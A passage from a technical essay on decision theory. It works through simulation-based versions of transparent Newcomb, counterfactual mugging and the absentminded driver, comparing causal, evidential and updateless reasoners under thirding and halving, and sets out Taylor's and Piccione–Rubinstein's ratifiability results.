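The choice between thirding and halving matters little here. Both give a credence in being the copy of 1/2 when *p* = 1 and of 1 when *p* = 0. For policies in between, a halver who thinks seeing a full box is no evidence about the real box gives probability *p* to the real box being full and divides that equally between being the copy and being real, so the credence in being real is *p*/2. With a $1,500 prize, this halver settles on leaving the small box about 81% of the time and earns about $1,558, roughly $4 less than the best policy.

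### When the forecast concerns an empty box

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one *empty*. The predictor now has to show the copy an empty large box, so an agent who sees a full one must be real and takes both boxes. An agent who sees an empty one might be the copy.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent leaves the small box when the large one is empty. The copy always sees an empty box, and the real agent sees one with probability 1 − *q*. The same reasoning as before gives:

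credence in being the simulation = 1 / (2 − *q*)

value of the policy = *q*(*M* + *K*) + (1 − *q*)²*K*

causal gain from leaving *K* = (*M* − *K* + 2*qK*) / (2 − *q*)

An agent settled on leaving the small box will see an empty large box only if it is the copy, because the predictor fills the real large box after the copy leaves the small one. The agent therefore knows that leaving $1,000 beside an empty box costs it nothing and is worth $1,001,000 to the real agent, even though the sacrifice looks pointless. An agent settled on taking both boxes has a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. It expects to gain $499,500 by leaving the small box, so its policy is not ratifiable.

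If an agent is certain to leave the small box whenever it sees the large one empty, the real agent never has to make that sacrifice. This removes the difficulty with a $1,500 prize, since the policy is ratifiable and earns $2,500. A prize below $1,000 raises a different difficulty. With a $500 prize, leaving the small box and taking both are each ratifiable, but the first policy earns $1,500 and the second only $1,000. An agent settled on taking both expects to lose $250 by departing from its policy, even though it would earn more if its policy were to leave the small box.

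Gary Drescher's stricter rule rewards only agents who would leave the small box whether they see the large box full or empty. This rule is harder for a causal reasoner because leaving the small box in one case helps only if the agent would also leave it in the other.

### Simulating both sights

In the blog post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Dawn Drescher (2022; not Gary Drescher) sorts agents into four types by what they do when they see that the large box is full or empty. One-boxers always leave the small box, and two-boxers always take both. Conformists leave the small box when the large one is full and take both when it is empty, while rebels do the reverse.

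The rebel does the opposite of any forecast of what it will actually do. Neal points out that the conformist is awkward too, because it makes either forecast come true. He considers transparent versions "not entirely coherent" for these reasons, and notes that the forecast now has a causal effect on the choice, unlike in the standard problem.

Dawn Drescher compares three simulation schemes:

- **One simulation.** The predictor tests the response to only one sight, so it can't tell all four types apart.
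- **Two simulations.** The predictor tests both sights. It fills the box for a one-boxer, leaves it empty for a two-boxer, and needs a default for conformists and rebels. She finds an empty box the more natural default.
- **One and a half simulations.** The predictor tests one sight and stops if the response fits it, meaning that the agent leaves the small box beside a full one or takes both when the large one is empty. Otherwise, it tests the other sight too.

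The table shows the real agent's average earnings with the usual prizes. Every column assumes an empty default, and the last also assumes that a coin toss decides which sight comes first.

| Policy | One copy, shown a full box | One copy, shown an empty box | Two copies | One and a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
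| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |

The best response to seeing a full or an empty box therefore depends on what the predictor simulates. If it simulates the agent seeing a full box, conformists do as well as one-boxers, and would do slightly better if the predictor sometimes left the box empty by mistake. If it simulates the agent seeing an empty box, rebels do best. Under the one-and-a-half scheme, a conformist gets the million only if the predictor simulates the full box first. If it simulates the empty box first, the copy takes both boxes, the predictor stops because this is consistent with an empty box, and the real agent sees an empty box.

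Dawn Drescher argues that both causal and evidential reasoners should leave the small box once they realise that they may be simulations. For the two-simulation scheme, she puts the probability of being in a simulation at 2/3. That is correct before the agent looks, since there are two copies and one real agent. But seeing a full box is evidence about which of the three the agent is. If the agent is a settled one-boxer, the real agent and one copy see a full box, while the other copy sees an empty one, so the credence in being a copy falls to 1/2. A settled two-boxer who sees a full box has a credence of 1 that it is a copy, because the real agent sees an empty box.

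The figure of 2/3 is still correct after looking if the agent has no idea what it will do and thinks the real box equally likely to be full or empty. One copy and, on average, half a real agent then see a full box, so the probability of being the copy is 1 / 1.5. Dawn Drescher considers this sort of agent and sets aside those who know their own inclinations. She worries that an agent inclined to leave the small box would see a full box, grow more confident of being real, and so be tempted to take both. But by the formula 1 / (1 + *p*), a one-boxer's growing confidence in its own choice can never bring its credence in being a copy below 1/2, either under the two-simulation scheme or with a single copy shown a full box.

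When the large box holds $1 million, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2 has no practical effect. If the predictor tests only a full box, an agent settled on leaving the small box needs a credence of just over 1 in 1,000 to have a causal reason to do so. But the difference can matter with smaller prizes. Suppose the large box holds $1,600. With a credence of 2/3, leaving the small box appears to gain about $67 at each decision, so always leaving it looks stable. With the correct credence of 1/2, leaving it loses $200 at each decision. The best policy leaves the small box 80% of the time and earns $1,640, $40 more than always leaving it.

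Dawn Drescher also considers whether an agent could exploit its knowledge of its own policy. Suppose it has privately decided to take both boxes, without binding itself, and then sees a full box. If it is the copy, it should leave the small box. If it is real, its copy must have left the small box, and it should now take both. Ideally the agent would act differently in each position, but it can't do so because it can't tell which one it is in.

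### A perfect predictor and an impossible choice

Doubt about being the simulation also helps when the predictor is perfect. The agent then has zero probability of taking both boxes when the full box is real, so the evidential formula, which calculates the expected payoff given that the agent does this, divides by zero. A standard remedy is to suppose the agent occasionally acts at random, so every act has some chance of happening. This fails if the predictor also foresees the random acts, because it will leave the box empty whenever the agent is about to take both.

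*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* argues that people usually resolve the difficulty by allowing that the agent may be a simulation. But it treats this as a convention about how to read the problem, and rejects the idea that the agent could be inside the simulation. A commenter wrote the agent and the predictor as a short program to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome. In the program, the predictor shows a simulated full box to a copy of the agent, the copy takes both boxes, and the real agent finds the large box empty.

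If the agent may be the copy, it is therefore possible to take both boxes when the large one is full, and the evidential reasoner can complete its calculation. If it takes both, it must be the copy, and the real agent will get $1,000. If it leaves the small box, the real agent gets $1,000,000 whether or not the chooser is the copy. So the evidential reasoner also leaves the small box, although it takes both when it is sure that the money is real.

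## Can it make an agent pay after the coin has fallen against it?

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the predictor tells the agent that a fair coin fell tails and asks for $100. If the coin falls heads, the agent gets $10,000, but only if it would have paid on tails. A causal reasoner will pay only if it doubts that the coin fell tails. It has grounds for doubt if the predictor relies on simulation, because the predictor must then run a copy of the agent that hears "tails", whichever way the coin fell, to find out how the agent would respond.

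### A copy that runs only on heads

On tails the predictor doesn't need a forecast, because it can ask the agent for the money. So suppose it tosses the coin first and runs a copy of the agent only if the coin lands heads. If the copy pays, the real agent gets $10,000 without having to choose. On tails, the real agent decides whether to hand over $100.

Someone who hears "tails" is therefore either the real agent on tails or the copy on heads. Each side of the coin has a probability of one half and produces exactly one such chooser, so thirding and halving agree that the credence in each position is 1/2. The announcement turns out to be no evidence about the coin. The causal gain from paying is:

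0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The causal reasoner's expected value from paying equals the value Nesov calculated for a policy of paying, judged before the toss, because each game contains one choice. The causal reasoner should pay if its credence in being the copy is above 1 in 101. An updateless reasoner should pay if the probability of heads before the toss is above the same threshold.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reaches the same verdict for a $100 payment and a $1,000,000 prize, with a gain of $499,950. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the predictor makes a forecast only on heads. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) also lists counterfactual mugging with a simulating predictor among the problems its theorem covers. In the title, UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory and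 SIA is thirding.

The updateless reasoner pays even though it accepts that the coin fell tails. The causal reasoner pays because the coin may have fallen heads, and it would keep its money if it could confirm that it was real. Nesov's stipulation about parallel worlds doesn't affect this argument, since the copy would be in the same world as the $10,000.

The argument is harder to reconcile with the predictor's absolute honesty in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. The predictor tells the agent that the coin fell tails and that nothing else will depend on what the agent does. A copy simulated after the coin fell heads would hear the same two statements, and both would be false, so the argument works only if the predictor's honesty doesn't extend to its copies. The agent must also have no independent evidence about the coin, which may not hold if the coin was a mathematical fact or fell long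 ago.

As in Newcomb's problem, the copy has to care about what the real agent receives. If it cares only about itself, it gives no weight to the $10,000, and paying has an expected cost of $50.

### Why any prize larger than the payment is enough

Let *B* be the prize, *C* the payment and *p* the probability that the agent's policy pays. With a copy only on heads:

value of the policy = *p*(*B* − *C*) / 2

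causal gain from paying = (*B* − *C*) / 2

The causal gain doesn't depend on *p*. If the prize is larger than the payment, always paying is the only ratifiable policy and the best one. If the prize is smaller, the same is true of always refusing. For example, with a $150 prize and a $100 payment, paying gains $25 whatever the agent expects itself to do.

Neither pure policy was ratifiable in transparent Newcomb when the prizes were in the same ratio, $1,500 and $1,000. The more inclined an agent is to leave the small box behind, the more likely it is to be the real agent, who loses $1,000 by doing so.

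In the mugging, the real agent faces a choice on tails regardless of what any copy does, and the copy faces one on heads regardless of what the real agent would do, so the credence in being the copy is 1/2 for every policy. The payment is made only on tails and the prize is given only on heads, so neither affects what the other is worth. It doesn't matter whether the copy can randomise independently of the real agent, because no game contains both a copy and a real agent with a choice to make.

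The match also holds when the predictor makes errors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it does the opposite of what the copy's choice calls for. The copy's payment then raises the chance of the prize from 1% to 99%, so the causal gain from paying is 0.5 × $9,800 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,850. Judged in advance, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50, also a difference of $4,850. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

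### Simulating before the toss

A predictor might make its forecast before it tosses the coin. It then runs a copy of the agent in every game, but the copy's choice matters only if the coin lands heads. Someone can now hear "tails" in three positions: as the copy in a game that lands heads, as the copy in a game that lands tails, or as the real agent after tails.

Each position contains half a chooser on average, so thirding gives each a credence of 1/3. The copy in a tails game has no effect on anyone's money, which leaves:

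1/3 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300

There are 1.5 choices per game on average, so a gain of $3,300 per choice is again $4,950 per game. The gain per choice is smaller than before, but it is still positive exactly when the prize is larger than the payment.

Halving gives a different answer. A halver keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each and splits the half for tails between the copy and the real agent, which leaves a credence of only 1/4 in being the real payer:

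1/2 × $10,000 − 1/4 × $100 = $4,975

| When the copy runs | Rule | Copy, heads | Copy, tails | Real agent, tails | Gain from paying $100 | Highest payment worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on heads | Either | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | $4,950 | $10,000 |
| Before the toss | Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $3,300 | $10,000 |
| Before the toss | Halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $4,975 | $20,000 |

The halver correctly pays when asked for $100, but it would also pay any amount up to twice the prize. If the predictor asked for $12,000, a policy of paying would lose $1,000 per game on average. The thirder expects to lose about $667 by paying, so it refuses, while the halver expects to gain $2,000, so it pays.

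The halver's calculation also has the odd implication that an agent who learned it was the copy would have to give heads a probability of 2/3, although the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Some halvers may prefer to give an untossed coin an even chance of landing heads. They would value paying at 3/4 × 1/2 × $10,000 minus a quarter of the payment, and so would pay up to $15,000, which is still too much.

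*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) traces this kind of mistake, in games based on Sleeping Beauty, to a causal reasoner's use of halving, which gives too little weight to each awakening on the side of the coin that produces many. In the mugging, tails produces two choosers and heads only one, so the halver gives too little weight to the position in which it loses money. In Newcomb's problem with the 75% accurate predictor, the side with the copy had two choosers, and the halver was too reluctant to take one box.

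A thirder doesn't need to know when the predictor runs its simulation. If it assigns probability *t* to the predictor running a copy in every game and 1 − *t* to the predictor running one only on heads, its gain from paying is (*B* − *C*) / (2 + *t*). Uncertainty about the timing changes the size of this gain but not its sign.

### Two copies and a losing game

Under Yudkowsky's 2009 post about decision problems he couldn't solve, one reader proposed that an agent should pay because it might be the predictor's simulation, and that its credence should depend on how many simulations there are. Another reader replied with a counterexample. The payment is $101, the prize is only $100, and the predictor happens to run two simulations instead of one. The credence in being a simulation is then 2/3, and the proposal seems to give:

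2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

Yet someone who always pays loses 50 cents per game on average, since 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. The objector concluded that this way of counting couldn't be right.

The credence of 2/3 follows from thirding if both copies run only on heads. But the argument also credits each copy with the whole $100, which is doubtful. The first reader answered that two copies can't each make the predictor pay on their own, so the agent must pay twice in simulation to receive the prize once. Whether this reply works depends on how the predictor combines the two copies' choices, which the objection doesn't specify.

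Suppose first that the predictor gives the prize only if both copies pay. A copy's payment then makes a difference only if the other copy pays too, which has probability *p*:

causal gain = 2/3 × *p* × $100 − 1/3 × $101

An agent certain that it always pays expects the other copy to pay, so if it is a copy itself, its payment secures the whole $100. It calculates an expected gain of $33 from paying and keeps paying. An agent certain that it always refuses expects the other copy to refuse, so paying would achieve nothing on heads and lose $101 on tails, an expected loss of $33.67. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, although paying is worth −$0.50 and refusing $0.

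A third ratifiable policy, paying with probability 0.505, is the worst available. An agent that follows it is indifferent between its two acts and loses $12.75 per game on average. It often pays $101 on tails, but on heads both copies pay only about a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the predictor picks one of the two copies at random and follows its choice. Each copy has half a chance of deciding the matter, whatever the other does:

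causal gain = 2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ −$0.33

Refusing is the only ratifiable choice. A policy of paying loses 50 cents per game, and with an average of 1.5 choices per game, that is about 33 cents per choice.

A predictor could also give the prize if at least one copy pays. An agent certain to refuse would then gain $33 by paying, and an agent certain to pay would lose $33.67 by paying. The only ratifiable policy is to pay with probability 0.495, which earns $12.25 per game if the copies randomise independently. Paying can therefore be worthwhile in a game where always paying loses money. Neal argues from his own case with three simulations that, if randomising can help, it is a mistake to think of the real and simulated participants as one person who necessarily makes one choice.

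| The predictor gives the prize if | Gain from paying, for an agent sure to pay | Gain from paying, for an agent sure to refuse | Ratifiable policies and their average results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies pay | $33 | −$33.67 | Always pay, −$0.50; never pay, $0; pay 50.5% of the time, −$12.75 |
| A randomly chosen copy pays | −$0.33 | −$0.33 | Never pay, $0 |
| At least one copy pays | −$33.67 | $33 | Pay 49.5% of the time, $12.25 |

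As in transparent Newcomb, the causal gain in each row follows the slope of the policy's value. When both copies must pay, the policy is worth 50*p*² − 50.5*p* dollars, so the slope is 100*p* − 50.5, which is 1.5 times the causal gain. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) states the same link as a general rule. At *p* = 1 the slope is positive, so paying slightly less often would lower the policy's value, even though never paying would be better than always paying.

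The naive count therefore gives the right causal gain when both copies must pay and the agent is already sure that it will pay, or when one copy's payment is enough and the agent is sure that it will refuse. In both cases, the agent expects its own choice as a copy to decide the whole prize. But it is a mistake to treat the $33 as a reason to adopt the policy of always paying. If both copies switch from refusing to paying, the real agent gains $100 on heads, but the naive count adds $100 for each copy and gets $200.

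An evidential reasoner that uses thirding makes this mistake. It treats its own payment as evidence that the other copy pays too, so it credits itself with the full $100 even when the predictor follows only one copy chosen at random. It therefore pays and loses money under all three rules. A commenter on Taylor's post, citing work by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, notes that evidential reasoners need a form of halving to agree with the best policy. In this game, halving gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the evidential reasoner correctly expects to lose 50 cents by always paying.

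Halving gives the causal reasoner the right answer in some games but not in others. With a credence of 1/2 in being real, it refuses to pay $101 whenever both copies must pay. But if the predictor follows one copy at random and asks for $60, a policy of paying earns an average of $20 per game, and the causal halver still refuses because it calculates an expected loss of $5 (1/2 × $50 − 1/2 × $60). The thirder expects to gain about $13 and pays.

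*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proves that causal thirders maximise their expected payoff, however many copies there are, when each choice adds a separate amount to the total. This condition holds in the mugging when there is a single copy, or when there are two and one chosen at random decides. It fails when two copies must both pay, because each one's payment is worth something only if the other pays.

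This can also hurt an agent in Nesov's original game. With a $10,000 prize, a $100 payment and two copies who must both pay, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in advance. But an agent certain that it will refuse expects the other copy to refuse too, so it expects to lose about $33 by paying. It would pay if it thought the other copy had more than a 1 in 200 chance of paying. Otherwise it keeps refusing, which is worth nothing.

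### Bill's simulation

In the same thread, the objector proposed another case, in which the predictor runs no conscious simulation. The agent has a penniless friend, Bill. If the coin lands heads, Bill creates a copy of the agent as it was just before the game and lets the copy hear that the coin fell tails and that the predictor wants money. Bill has no influence on the predictor or the prize. Someone who hears "tails" is again equally likely to be real or a copy, so the objector thought the simulation argument would imply that the agent should pay.

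It doesn't. A payment by Bill's copy changes nothing that the agent cares about:

0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50

The reader who had proposed the simulation argument gave the same answer, using a payment of $1,000 and so an expected loss of $500. Without Bill, an agent that heard "tails" would be sure it was real and would expect to lose the full $100. With one copy, Bill halves the expected loss, because the money is less likely to be real. If he ran a million copies, a thirder would expect to lose about a hundredth of a cent, but no number of copies would turn the loss into a gain. A copy gives a causal reason to pay only if its choice can affect the prize. With one copy, the agent would have such a reason only if it believed there was more than a 1% chance that the predictor was secretly using Bill's copy for its forecast.

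An updateless reasoner pays whether or not Bill exists, because a reliable predictor rewards a policy of paying no matter how it forecasts. Bill's case also shows a limit of the causal argument, because if the predictor forecasts without a copy, the causal reasoner keeps its $100 and forgoes a policy worth $4,950.

The objector replied that the missing causal link was irrelevant, because if the coin landed heads and the predictor is perfect, a copy can be certain that the real agent gets the prize if and only if the copy pays. An evidential reasoner would agree. Without Bill, it is sure of tails and refuses. With Bill, it has a credence of 1/2 in heads and counts its payment as a sign of the $10,000, so it values paying at $4,950. Bill's copy was meant to challenge people who take the simulation argument seriously, but the evidential reasoner is the one whose answer depends on whether a penniless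 bystander runs a copy.

The objector then offered a version with no copies. On heads, Bill temporarily receives any winnings and imitates the predictor asking for money. If the agent pays him, he returns the payment along with the winnings. The agent is now certain that it is real but can't tell whether it is talking to Bill or to the predictor. A causal reasoner has no reason to pay if Bill would hand over the winnings even after a refusal. If Bill would keep them, the agent's choice depends on what it expects to do. An agent that expects to pay believes that on heads Bill is holding $10,000 it can recover, so it expects to gain $4,950 by paying. An agent that expects to refuse believes Bill has no winnings to return, so it expects to lose $50 by paying. Both policies are therefore ratifiable.

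Bill can also be added to the game in which the predictor does run a copy on heads. A thirder then gives equal credence to being the real agent, the predictor's copy and Bill's copy. The gain from paying falls from $4,950 to $3,300 per choice, but there are now 1.5 choices per game on average, so the total gain is the same. Cooper and colleagues show that, in general, adding a simulation to a model and ignoring its choice changes the agent's credences but not which policies are ratifiable.

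Halving lacks this protection. With a $150 prize and a $100 payment, a causal halver expects to gain $25 by paying if the predictor's copy is the only one, so it pays. If Bill runs his copy too, the halver's credence in being the predictor's copy falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while its credence in being real stays at 1/2. It then expects to lose $12.50 by paying, so it refuses.

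## Does a causal reasoner who counts this way always reach the updateless policy?

So far, the updateless policy has been ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding whenever the predictor has run copies that randomise independently. A theorem guarantees this, but it doesn't rule out other ratifiable policies. A causal reasoner who expects to follow one of those may stay with it even if it earns far less than the updateless policy.

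### The absentminded driver

The theorem comes from economics and was not originally about predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) studies people who forget what they have already done. Its main example is a driver in a bar planning the way home. Taking the first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), taking the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows that on reaching one, they won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

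The driver may face the same choice twice without knowing which time it is, much like an agent who might be the predictor's copy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists simulation among the situations such games can model. For example, someone might simulate an agent to check whether it will be trustworthy later, and the real agent won't have access to what the simulated one saw.

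A driver who can't randomise should plan to continue at both exits, because exiting at both is worth nothing. But when a driver with this plan reaches an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Randomising helps. If the driver continues with probability *x* at each exit, the plan is worth:

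4*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*² = 4*x* − 3*x*²

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 on average. A driver who follows it and uses thirding has a credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit. Whether the driver, on reaching an exit, still thinks the plan is best depends on what else they think would change with their present choice.

Suppose the driver assumes that any new probability chosen now will also apply at the other exit. The driver would then prefer to continue only a third of the time, and so would depart from the best plan. This combination of evidential reasoning and thirding also lost money in the mugging with two copies. Suppose instead that the driver takes the choice at the other exit as given and considers changing only this one. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, also 1.6, because a driver who continues past the first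 exit can expect 2 on average from the second. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

The test for ratifiability is to change one choice while holding the others fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy always passes this test, but they didn't think this way of reasoning was right in every case. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) find the reasoning appealing and report that other game theorists have defended it forcefully. A causal reasoner has its own reason to accept it, because choosing differently at one exit doesn't cause the driver to use a different rule at the other.

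### Taylor's setting

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem already covered problems with several observations. Taylor's 2016 post proves the result again in a setting that makes the connection with predictors explicit. A problem in this setting has the following parts:

- a set of states, with a probability for each state of being the one where the problem starts;
- an observation that the agent makes in each state, which may be the same in several states;
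- a set of acts, and for each state and act, the probabilities of the states that could come next;
- a payoff for each way the problem can end.

The agent has no memory, so its act can depend only on its current observation. A policy gives the probability of each act for each observation. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of choices is finite.

Transparent Newcomb, with one copy shown a full box, needs three states in which someone chooses:

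| State | Observation | After leaving the small box | After taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Full | Real agent, full box | Real agent, empty box |
| Real agent, full box | Full | Ends with $1,000,000 | Ends with $1,001,000 |
| Real agent, empty box | Empty | Ends with $0 | Ends with $1,000 |

The copy and the real agent with a full box see the same thing, so the same part of the policy governs both. Taylor counts transparent Newcomb, like the mugging, as an instance only by assuming that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Whoever writes down the problem has to make that assumption at the start, by deciding which parts of the world count as the agent making a choice.

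The theorem says that in any such problem, every updateless policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose that under policy *π*, the agent sometimes chooses act *a* when it observes *o*. The proof works by shifting a small probability *ε* from *a* to another act, *b*, wherever the agent observes *o*.

Let N(*s*) be the expected number of times the agent visits state *s* under *π*. At each visit to a state where it observes *o*, there is a chance *ε* that the shift replaces *a* with *b*. The chance that it does so twice in the same run of the problem is only of order *ε*², which is negligible when *ε* is small enough. So the effect of the shift is approximately the sum of the effects of single departures, with *π* governing every other choice:

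change in the policy's value ≈ *ε* × sum over states *s* with observation *o* of N(*s*) × (value of *b* at *s* − value of *a* at *s*)

Here the value of an act at *s* is the expected payoff if the agent does it there once and otherwise follows *π*. Thirding sets the agent's credence in being at *s* to N(*s*) divided by N(*o*), the total expected number of visits to states with that observation. Therefore:

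change in the policy's value ≈ *ε* × N(*o*) × causal gain from doing *b* instead of *a*

If *π* is the best policy, the causal reasoner sees no gain in switching to *b*. If it did, a small enough shift towards *b* would raise the value of *π*.

In the driver's case, the slope of the plan's value is 4 − 6*x*, and the causal gain from continuing is (4 − 6*x*) / (1 + *x*). The denominator is the expected number of exits at which the driver chooses. Both expressions are zero when *x* is 2/3.

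The causal reasoner imagines changing one act, while a change of policy affects every act that follows the same observation. For a small shift in probability, however, the two changes have proportional effects on expected value. The proof needs thirding because the expected number of visits to a state determines how much that state contributes.

Tewolde and colleagues also conclude that at least one ratifiable policy exists if copies randomise independently. A policy's value is then a polynomial in its probabilities, so there is always a best policy, and the best policy is ratifiable. A causal reasoner can lack a ratifiable policy only if an assumption of the theorem fails.

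Cooper and colleagues give an example in which independent randomisation fails. The agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor runs one copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither box, the predictor chooses one at random. When the copy and the real agent randomise independently, an agent that picks a box by tossing a coin finds the money half the time and earns 50 cents on average. Tossing a coin is then the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

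If the copy's and the real agent's random choices always match, the real agent always picks the empty box and loses $1. The best policy is then to take neither. But a causal reasoner who is certain to take neither expects that, if it is real, the money is equally likely to be in either box, so paying for one would gain 50 cents on average. If it is the copy, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will refuse both. It therefore prefers to take a box. The proof doesn't apply here because a small shift changes both agents' acts on the same occasions. The chance of two changes in one run is then *ε*, not *ε*², which is too large to ignore.

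### A worse policy can also be ratifiable

The theorem shows that no small change would improve the best policy, but it doesn't show that every policy with this property is the best.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, showed the problem by changing the driver's payoffs. The first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should continue both times. But a driver may be certain that they will exit at every opportunity. On reaching an exit, they then know it is the first, because they would never have driven past it. If they continue just this once, they expect to take the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, although it earns half as much as always continuing.

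If the driver continues with probability *x*, the plan is now worth:

(1 − *x*) + 2*x*² = 1 − *x* + 2*x*²

At *x* = 0, continuing slightly more often makes the plan worse, because a driver who passes the first exit will nearly always take the second, which is worth nothing. The value falls to 0.875 at *x* = 1/4, then rises to 2 at *x* = 1. The plan *x* = 1/4 is also ratifiable. Its causal gain is zero, so the driver is indifferent, even though every other plan is better.

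A defender of causal decision theory could reply that the driver responds correctly to a bad situation, since anyone who is going to take the second exit should take the first. That is true, but the situation is bad only because of the driver's own expected choice. The causal calculation gives no reason to revise that choice, because each choice is right given the other, even though the two are wrong together.

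### Transparent Newcomb with both sights

The same failure can occur in transparent Newcomb under Gary Drescher's stricter rule, which rewards only agents who would leave the small box whether they see the large box full or empty. Suppose the predictor tests this with two copies of the agent, one that sees the large box full and one that sees it empty.

An agent who is certain to leave the small box in both cases has good causal reasons to do so. If it sees a full box, it is equally likely to be real or a copy:

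0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If the agent sees an empty box, it must be a copy, since the real box will be full. Leaving the small box is then worth $1,000,000 to the real agent and costs nothing. The policy is ratifiable and earns $1,000,000.

Now take an agent who is certain to take both boxes whatever it sees. If it sees a full box, it must be a copy, but leaving the small box would achieve nothing, because it expects the other copy to take both. If it sees an empty box, it is equally likely to be real or a copy. As a copy it again can't change the forecast alone, and as the real agent it would lose $1,000:

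0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500

Always taking both boxes earns only $1,000, but it is also ratifiable, because no single departure from it helps. When the predictor tested only the response to a full box, uncertainty about whether one is the copy was enough to rule this policy out.

An agent that changes its whole response to only one sight becomes either a conformist, who also earns $1,000 here, or a rebel, who earns nothing. The agent has to change its responses to both sights to get the million.

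The 1% error rate in Gary Drescher's version gives the agent slightly more reason to keep the bad policy. A settled two-boxer who sees a full box might be a real agent who has benefited from an error. It therefore expects to lose about $10 by leaving the small box, whereas without errors it would be indifferent.

But the bad policy depends on the agent being almost certain of what it would do. With $1 million in the large box and a 1% error rate, an agent who sees a full box has a causal reason to leave the small one if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the copy shown an empty box will leave it. An agent who sees an empty box has a causal reason to leave the small one if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the copy shown a full box will leave it. An agent with ordinary doubts about its own dispositions could easily pass both thresholds,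 and leaving the small box in either case makes leaving it in the other more attractive. The bad policy is harder to escape when the prize is smaller. If the large box can hold only $3,000 and the predictor never errs, the second threshold rises to about 38%, although always leaving the small box still earns three times as much as always taking both.

### How much has to change at once

The driver makes both choices after the same observation, whereas the choices in the strict version of transparent Newcomb follow different observations. An evidential reasoner treats its present choice as a sign of what it does whenever it makes the same observation. Suppose it uses the form of halving that gives each course of events its original probability, adjusted only for the fact that the observation occurs at least once. It then compares ways of responding every time it makes that observation. In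 Wei Dai's example, it switches to always continuing, which is worth 2. In the strict version of transparent Newcomb, it gets stuck just as the causal reasoner does, because it would have to change its response to more than one observation.

Tewolde and colleagues give an example that separates the causal, evidential and updateless approaches. The agent first chooses left, centre or right. If it goes left, it faces the same choice once more, with no memory of the first. If it goes right, it then chooses between X and Y without knowing whether it went left first. Going left, then right, then choosing X pays 5. Going right immediately and then choosing Y pays 1. Everything else pays 0.

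| Policy | Average payoff | Would one changed act help? | Would a new response to one observation help? | Is there a better policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right, then Y | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Left or right with equal chance, then X | 1.25 | No | No | No |

The agent in the first row can't get the payoff of 5 by departing from centre once, because it would have to go left and then right, and it expects to choose centre the other time. An evidential reasoner sees that randomising between left and right would help. The agent in the second row would have to randomise at the first choice and switch from Y to X at the second. Making only one of these changes doesn't help, so the evidential reasoner also keeps its policy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, every updateless policy is stable for the evidential reasoner who uses this form of halving,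 and every policy stable for that reasoner is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding.

Agents who remember their past observations and acts don't have this problem. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, such an agent's plan is best if changing a single choice, at any point the agent might reach, can't improve it. The agent can settle the last choice first and then work backwards, knowing what it will do later. An agent who might be a copy can't order its choices this way because it doesn't know which one it is making.

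A causal reasoner could reach the updateless policy by listing all the ratifiable policies and choosing the one with the highest value judged in advance. This would work whenever the theorem applies, since the updateless policy is then on the list. But the final comparison is the one an updateless reasoner makes, and the agent's causal reasoning at the moment of choice gives it no reason to compare policies this way.

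It isn't a computational shortcut either. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives a similar result for all policies, not just ratifiable ones, even when a small error is allowed. Finding some ratifiable policy is probably easier. An agent can start with any policy and keep making small changes that raise its value, but it may end up with a poor policy that no small change improves.

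### When the forecast jumps

In all these examples, the updateless policy was one of the ratifiable policies, provided the copies randomised independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for dividing credence can guarantee this if the dependence function, which maps the agent's policy to the forecast, can be discontinuous.

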